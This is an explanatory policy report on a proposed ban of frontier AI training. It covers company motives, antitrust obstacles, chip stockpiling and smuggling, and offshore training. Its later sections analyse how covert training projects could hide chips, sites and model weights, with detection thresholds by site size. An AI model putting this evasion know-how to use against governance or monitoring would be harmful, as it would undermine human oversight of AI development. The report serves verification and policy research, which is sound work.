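Altman and Amodei repeated the message at the UN Security Council on 23 September, hours after Sanders and Casar presented their bill. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make its releases safe. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was unconvinced by companies that say they are trapped in a race. He told the council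 that the race is "the product of choices," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### What the companies did next

At least four motives could explain these appeals. The executives may be sincerely afraid. They may want a rule that binds their competitors too, or hope that a mild law will prevent a strict one. Or they may want rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. A frightened company is likely to make some sacrifices even when its rivals don't, while one that mainly wants to avoid strict rules is likely to support weak ones and carry on as before.

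OpenAI did accept some restrictions and delays. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause its own training. In August it judged that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, and restricted access to it. The company had promised in 2025 to halt development at that level until it had strong safeguards, but it released Astra on 3 September. On 29 September it launched a range of products that let AI work more independently. The same day, a newspaper reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-in. Altman also delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the delay may have had other causes, such as the company's large losses.

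OpenAI's record suggests that its fear is real but limited. It slowed down just after losing control of its own models, when not slowing down would have looked reckless, and it sped up again within weeks.

Anthropic's position is harder to explain, because it has warned about the danger more consistently than its rivals, but the bill it circulated within weeks of Amodei's essay contained no limit on the pace of development. Cimino said that the ideas in the essay were too new to write into law, and that Anthropic would explore in the coming months how the government could control the pace. Thezvi replied that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it wants.

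The draft's timing counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic wrote it to head off a ban. It was based on a framework the company had published in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and three months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In June Anthropic also said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, according to CNA. The most likely reason it did not ask for more in October, when more had become possible, is that it wants a slowdown that applies to everyone but fears giving this administration the power to stop one company.

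Meta's behaviour looks most like an attempt to avoid strict rules. It spent heavily on elections and signed an accord that carries no penalties. Hassabis and Musk have publicly supported a slowdown, but neither seems to have given up much for it yet. A slowdown could hurt Musk's company, though, by reducing demand for the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic.

There is less evidence that the companies want to shut out small competitors. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and the complaint that Anthropic's draft would apply to start-ups came from a critic. Informal arrangements may favour large companies more. In August the White House discussed rules for frontier models with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't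 happy*). A pause that left existing models on sale would also protect the companies that already have good ones.

The employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill provide the clearest evidence of sincere fear. They probably own shares in their companies, and the bill would make part of their work a crime, so a wish to hold back competitors hardly explains their support. However, endorsing a bill that will probably fail is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and these employees may be a small minority.

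Wanting a rule that binds everyone explains more of this behaviour than any other motive. This motive is compatible with real fear, and the letter's signatories say openly that no company can risk slowing down alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees, arguing that the danger is now great enough for a company to stop by itself and that this would make it easier for others to do the same. No leading developer has tested this with more than a brief pause.

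### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

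American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. The subscribers therefore need evidence that the four companies agreed to slow down together, and public statements on the same day may not be enough. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which would be difficult if no company actually slowed down. The companies might cite OpenAI's busy September as evidence that it did not.

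A real agreement to pause would face much greater legal risk. Courts are usually hostile to competitors who agree to produce less, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe, but the court held that the association could not defend its rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI developers could argue that their agreement was different because it delayed a dangerous technology rather than a remedy, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

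Even to prepare for a pause, each company would want to know what the others were training and when they planned to release it, but competitors who exchange such plans could be suspected of dividing up the market. Crowell & Moring raise a similar concern about the White House accord, whose signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards".

Asking the government for a ban carries much less legal risk. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Obeying a ban passed by Congress would not break antitrust law either. The risk is greatest in the transition period, when companies might want to agree to hold back but no law yet requires them to.

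The government could remove much of that risk. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests an approach modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Hammond would let AI companies share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays, though such an agreement would not bind China.

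Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results and incident reports. It would protect them less if they agreed to stop training, because private plaintiffs could still sue and, if they won, could collect three times their damages.

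## Stockpiling chips and moving work abroad

A developer or government that expects a ban can also prepare to continue despite it, by buying chips beforehand or arranging to train models somewhere the ban won't apply. Chinese companies have done both in response to American limits on chip exports. Their response is the closest evidence of how people would prepare for a ban, though export limits differ from a ban in important ways.

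### Why chips bought early could keep their value

Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile compute to keep unmonitored AI capacity after it starts. Barnett gives no example of a state doing this, so the claim is conjecture. But stockpiling could work because inspectors could follow new chips from the factory more easily than they could find chips already in use, especially smuggled ones, which often have no paperwork. A ban that tracked new production would cut off the supply of unregistered chips without removing the ones people already had.

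Chips usually lose value quickly because better ones replace them. After such a ban, stockpiled chips would hold their value better, because anyone who wanted an unregistered chip would have to settle for an old one. Better training methods would also make each chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would need 1,000 two years from now. A ban that restricted research would slow these improvements, and some of the stockpiled chips would break.

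A useful stockpile could be fairly small. About 770 H100s running at half their top speed could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 30 days, and they would cost about $24 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 26,000 H100s at the same speed. Many governments could afford the roughly $800 million those chips would cost, not counting buildings and power.

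Companies that intend to obey the ban have less reason to stockpile. Once nobody could legally train large models, demand for registered chips would probably fall, and companies could buy them more cheaply by waiting. But a company that expects a short pause has reason to stockpile if it wants to start training the day the pause ends. Unused capacity that builds up during a halt is called an overhang, and it could allow a sudden jump in what AI can do.

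### What Chinese companies bought before each round of controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s, then among Nvidia's best chips, before the controls tightened. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND predicted that this stockpile would keep DeepSeek competitive for the foreseeable future. But the purchase may have had little to do with the controls, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already used such chips for trading and research. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on a different chip, the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the new limits. The H800 stayed legal for a year, and Heim considers it as effective as the banned chips.

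By August 2023 Chinese companies feared that the US government would close this gap. The Financial Times reported that month that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $1 billion for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024. The new controls came in October, before Nvidia was due to deliver most of the chips, so ordering early did not ensure that the companies would get them.

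The next big round, in December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of the new requirements, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. But Reuters had already reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling this memory from Samsung because they expected a ban. This is probably the clearest case of companies in the AI industry buying ahead of a rule.

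In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month and none to customers in China in the next. It is unclear from these figures whether buyers had rushed to stock up before the controls, because DeepSeek's success had raised demand for chips anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes one Hong Kong company that traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, probably to beat the April controls, but that is a tiny amount for this market.

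China's government has at times kept American chips out. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025. It has also in effect blocked the H200, a better chip that the United States approved for sale in January 2026, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Mint reports that a large number of H200s are in Hong Kong, from where China could gradually let them in. China may have more reason than any other state to stockpile American chips, but so far it has often put its own chip industry first. It might let more in if it expected a worldwide ban.

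Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are nonetheless thought to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. According to Mint, smaller developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are in a weaker position because they make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. DeepSeek is in this position even though it bought chips early. Stockpiled chips become less competitive when rivals can keep buying better ones, as American companies have done since 2022. A worldwide moratorium would stop those purchases, so the stockpiled chips would stay useful for longer.

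### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend heavily on guesses about unobserved trade. For example, the first estimate would be far smaller if investigators detect 80% of smuggling than if they detect 10%.

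Smuggling seems to have grown as the controls tightened. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the volume was fairly low. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in the three months after the H20 restriction.

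Tighter rules don't explain all of the growth in chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by only about two thirds. Much of the remaining increase in computing power came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which buyers would have wanted regardless of the rules.

### How training moved to South-East Asia

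Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that training shifted steadily to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia after the H20 restriction began in April 2025. Foreign operators own the chips, and the Chinese customers' engineers can stay in China.

This was generally legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the operator ships nothing to the customer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have had reasons to leave this route open, since it let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies and left Washington able to threaten to cut off access later.

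In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025), which capped the computing power that dozens of countries could import, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that this had started a race among importers for each country's quota. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the rule, so any importers who had hurried to beat the caps had prepared for limits that never applied. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may have used the confusion that followed to buy Blackwell chips, although BIS maintains that these subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

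By this autumn China relied heavily on rented chips. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth, according to Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's estimate of China's total compute for 2026 as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including 1 million rented abroad. Before the latest controls, the institute expected the rented share to grow to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

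Rented chips matter more for frontier training than these shares suggest, because they sit in larger clusters than most chips inside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it could use to train its best models. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate, from April, put the overall share at more than a third, so these figures are all uncertain.

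### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS published a rule on 16 November that restricts this kind of renting, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which happens to be almost exactly the number that could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a month.

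The rule's other terms make it hard to avoid. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting the chips among linked sites, and the rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must assume that the rule applies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the operator later starts serving Chinese customers. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American and the supplier files monthly reports.

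The rule still has gaps. Its limit exempts chips used only for recommending products or content, which could matter a great deal for ByteDance. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, because the rule covers only data centres outside the United States.

Chinese companies had expected the rule. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites a Reuters report of 12 November that they were scrambling for overseas capacity. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Much of that growth would have happened anyway, because demand was rising everywhere. Some deals also collapsed early. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent at the start of November, after American officials raised concerns.

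Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will judge each application separately. During this 90-day period, a rented cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. A customer with a nearly finished model would have a strong reason to use the time. But so far the reports have been of disruption. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. By pulling out before the law requires it, lenders and suppliers can stop a rush to train models before the deadline.

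Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but VOA reports that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Tencent has also warned of delays. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, so the chip rule will not cause every delay.

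### Why a moratorium would be different

China never agreed to the export controls, and reselling restricted chips is legal there. If China had signed a moratorium, its police would be looking for the buyers. The amount of smuggling since 2022 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a ban that both governments wanted, though a better one if China refused to join or signed without meaning it.

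The controls also leave AI development legal. Alibaba can run its Nvidia chips openly and sell the resulting models. Under a ban on training, a large company with smuggled chips could not release a new frontier model without someone asking how the model was trained. Most commercial demand for smuggled chips would disappear, and the remaining buyers would be governments and others prepared to keep both the chips and the model secret.

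The record may understate the problem in one respect. The companies that moved training abroad were Chinese and short of chips and money, but a ban in the United States alone would displace the world's richest developers, which could offer a host country far more.

### Where displaced work could go

The United Arab Emirates looks like the most willing host for American developers. In July the United States approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without individual licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Malaysia already has large data centres, some of which may soon need new customers. An analyst told Mint that middlemen might lease capacity for Chinese companies in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are looking at Europe and the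 United States. Nobody has reported an American developer planning to move work abroad because of a possible ban.

Power and buildings would limit how much work could move. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the big Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad by 2029. The United States should have 56 gigawatts by the end of this year. No host country could take in the whole American industry quickly, but a single developer that started early and found a helpful government might move its frontier training within a year or two. By ChinaTalk's figures, Johor and Batam added more than half as much compute in ten months as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

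A developer that moved its work abroad would still need chips, and CNAS (2026) reports that American AI companies already can't get enough of them. The United States also controls exports of advanced chips made abroad with its technology. A government that had banned frontier training at home could refuse to license chips for the same work elsewhere.

Staff would be a bigger obstacle for American companies than they were for Chinese ones. Alibaba's engineers can train a model in Malaysia from their desks in China because that is legal in China. An engineer in California who did the same during an American ban would probably be breaking the law, depending on how Congress worded it. The company would have to persuade its best people to emigrate, and some might prefer to work on something else. By contrast, a Shanghai investor quoted by Mint worries that China's engineers will leave to follow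 the chips.

Large states can also pressure host countries. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). For now, offshore training is also easy to monitor, because three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants.

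Pressure works only if the larger state keeps it up, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Trump administration will enforce its own rule consistently. Still, these limits weaken the argument that China would overtake the United States if Washington stopped frontier development. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China has stayed close behind only with American help. If so, Washington could slow both countries by combining a pause at home with strict chip controls. That option may not last, as Mint cites a UBS estimate that Chinese manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors by 2028, up from 40% last year, though their chips are still well behind Nvidia's.

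### Would the threat of a ban scatter chips?

Some opponents of a pause think that merely threatening one would make it unenforceable. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a blogger who supported a pause interviews antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra argues that a huge amount of compute is already untracked, and that any threat of real regulation would raise the black-market price of compute so much that chips would "scatter instantly". Antra also doubts that any government could restrict training for more than three or four years without someone defecting. The blogger was more wary of a pause after the interview.

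Experience with chip export controls partly supports this, since higher prices seem to attract smugglers. Black-market sellers often charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that prices had recently doubled.

Chip smuggling would not expand instantly. It previously took two or three years to grow from a minor trade into a large one, even with China, the world's second-largest economy, as a customer. Most AI chips belong to a few big companies that earn a great deal by running models on them. Amazon or Google would not sell theirs to a broker in Hong Kong just because a ban looked likely. The chips most likely to be smuggled are those held by small cloud companies with debts to pay and those still on their way to a buyer. The newest chips are also hard to hide, since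 Nvidia sells many of them in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

A threatened ban might not raise chip prices at first. Buyers would pay more for an unregistered chip only if they expected inspectors to track registered ones, so a vague proposal would have much less effect than a credible plan to register every chip. The risk of stockpiling would be greatest after a government announced such a plan but before owners had to declare their chips.

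Even a small leak could cause trouble, however. The chips smuggled into China by 2025 were only about 3% of the world's compute, but they would be enough for more than 800 clusters that could each reach the MIRI limit in a month. Some of these chips are already in large clusters there, according to the Hindustan Times. A ban would have to deal with them even if no one dispersed more chips in anticipation of it.

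## Hidden projects and the chance of finding them

To keep training frontier models during a ban, a government or company would have to hide its chips, data centres, researchers and probably copies of existing models. This would be easiest to prepare before the ban. Nobody has reported a covert project that began because someone expected an AI ban, so the possible size of one can only be estimated. The estimates depend mostly on how many of the world's chips outsiders can trace and how big a data centre has to be before they can spot it.

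### The advantage of starting early

During the transition period there is no register of chips, so a buyer who keeps a purchase quiet usually breaks no rule. It is also legal for a developer to advertise for researchers and for a defence ministry to fit out a data centre on a military base. The first illegal act may come only when owners have to declare their chips and somebody leaves a site off the list. A government can therefore prepare a covert project before deciding whether to cheat, perhaps as insurance in case its rival cheats.

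A covert project would be much harder to expand once the ban is in force. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect inspectors to manage the first two. If so, a covert project would be limited to the chips it already had when the ban began.

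Recruiting would also get harder. Scher (2026), the lead researcher on the MIRI draft, guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A project that hired its team before the ban would avoid part of this problem, though some of the team might leave once the work became a crime. Barnett adds that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a secret programme recruited many of the best. Such recruiting would be less noticeable before a ban, when researchers often change employers anyway.

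### What gives a project away

Each part of a covert project leaves different traces:

| What someone hides | What could reveal it | Main weakness of these clues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records, payments | Records show who bought a chip, but it may have moved since |
| Sites | Satellite images, electricity use, building permits | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Research teams | Interviews, whistleblowers, hiring, searches of files | Loyal staff may say nothing |
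| Copies of weights | Whistleblowers, spying, signs that someone is running the model | A stored copy is tiny and gives off no signal |

Paper trails can prove particular violations while missing most of them. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that this is a tiny fraction of what smugglers had brought into China by then.

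### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

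The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The missing million would then be about 5% of the world's compute.

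That 5% is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because it assumes that a single project holds every missing chip. A site of that size would be nearly as big as today's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures. The missing chips are much more likely to belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide.

Some of the unaccounted-for chips may not exist. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that an error in its handling of Oracle's Nvidia chips had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the figures from before the correction, the error was as large as the whole stock they could not account for.

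However, the count covers who owns the chips, not where they are, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips. By September it had located 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Only three of those sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Public evidence therefore doesn't show where more than half of the world's AI compute is, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

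The missing share of AI compute should shrink as the total grows. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and a hidden million would be about 2% of it. Someone could use the same million chips to break a ban just as easily, because compute thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, not shares of the world total.

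### How small a site inspectors could spot

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and removing that heat usually takes large cooling towers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the combination stands out.

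Below that size, data centres quickly become harder to detect. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program that recognises them in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in its test it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a data centre a hundredth of that size.

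The table below shows how likely undisguised sites are to be found, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The last two columns show how long each site would take to reach the training limit in the MIRI draft (10^24 operations) and the pause threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill (10^25) if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of spotting it from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
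|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 6 hours | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Good, mainly by satellite | 2 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none | 8 months | 6 years |

A stricter limit is therefore harder to police. Sites too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed the MIRI limit in weeks or months. Enforcing the draft's rule against keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would depend on sales records, tips and owners' honesty, because satellites could hardly help. A model trained with 10^24 operations would be well behind today's frontier, so a breach on this scale might do little harm at first, but it would matter more each year as methods improved.

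Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that someone could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They warn that their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

How easily a hidden site can be found also depends on its chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is not hidden. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, about twice as much power per unit of compute as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A hidden site using Huawei's chips would therefore be easier to spot than one with the same amount of compute using Nvidia's, and more efficient chips will make every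 site harder to find.

### Whether a hidden project could keep pace

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, is more optimistic about finding chips. It published Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, on 9 July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that improved itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. The post's author wrote parts of Plan A, so the post is not an independent check on these figures.

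Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a similar figure in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace" with the open ones.

At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's compute was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for. The two figures are compatible because Plan A's inspectors could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, while Epoch AI had to work mainly from company reports, analysts' estimates and news stories. But a government may not declare all its data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute.

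Gan's model provides a rough test of the claim about pace. In the model, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

In this comparison, the open developer starts with 5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google owns. The hidden project starts with equally good AI and uses all its chips for research, but it can't buy more chips and learns no new methods from outside. The result depends heavily on how much compute limits research, which Scher notes nobody has publicly established. The middle column of the table therefore keeps Gan's assumption, while the last column assumes that the pace of research rises in direct proportion to compute.

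| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time if four times the compute doubles the pace | Time if four times the compute quadruples the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 7.6 years | 42 years |
| 1 million | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |

The open developer takes a year and a half, so Kokotajlo is right about pace in all four cases. The estimate of more than a decade is less certain, because it holds only if research depends on compute more heavily than Gan assumes. Chip failures would slow the hidden project further, and methods leaked to it would speed it up, possibly by a lot.

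A hidden project falls behind under Plan A because open projects keep improving their models. A complete halt would stop that improvement, so the argument that a hidden project couldn't keep pace is weak there. A project with 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents could carry out about 10^27 operations in 90 days, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and nobody obeying the ban could train a model with anything close to that much computation. Even a slow project might have time to finish, since MIRI's researchers expect that a halt might have to last for decades.

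A slower project gives inspectors more years to search, which helps them find it. If they had a 20% chance of finding it in any given year, it would have about an 18% chance of staying hidden for 7.6 years and about a 39% chance of staying hidden for 4.2 years. The 20% is invented, but the example shows why a ban could survive some hidden chips if the search for them continued.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

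Research needs far fewer chips than training. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

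Until then, the people involved are the best source of information. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, which is few enough for a verification agency to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

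Rewards might bring more people forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A foreign government running a secret laboratory probably wouldn't pay a fine, so a reward for exposing it would need other funding. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone whose government would treat the tip as treason.

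Many proposals rely on technical monitoring as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check how people use thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually work largely on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

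They expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. According to Astral Codex Ten, even the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. If a ban came sooner, its first inspectors would have to use mostly the methods that rely on people, at the time when a covert project would have the most to hide.

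Military data centres are a particular problem because, Barnett warns, states may refuse to let rivals inspect them. A state with no covert project has the same reasons to refuse as one with something to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but counting missiles and warheads is easier than finding out what a computer has been doing.

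### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

An inspector can watch a developer erase a model but can't tell whether another copy exists. Inspectors can at least compare the number of chips they find with the number the factories made. They have no such count for copies of a model's weights, because anyone with access can easily make another.

According to Barnett, the weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training also creates many copies, because developers run instances of a model on different chips and save versions of it along the way. Tamper-proof logs would help, but a developer might still extract the weights from its own hardware, much more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a developer that had erased every copy could not prove it.

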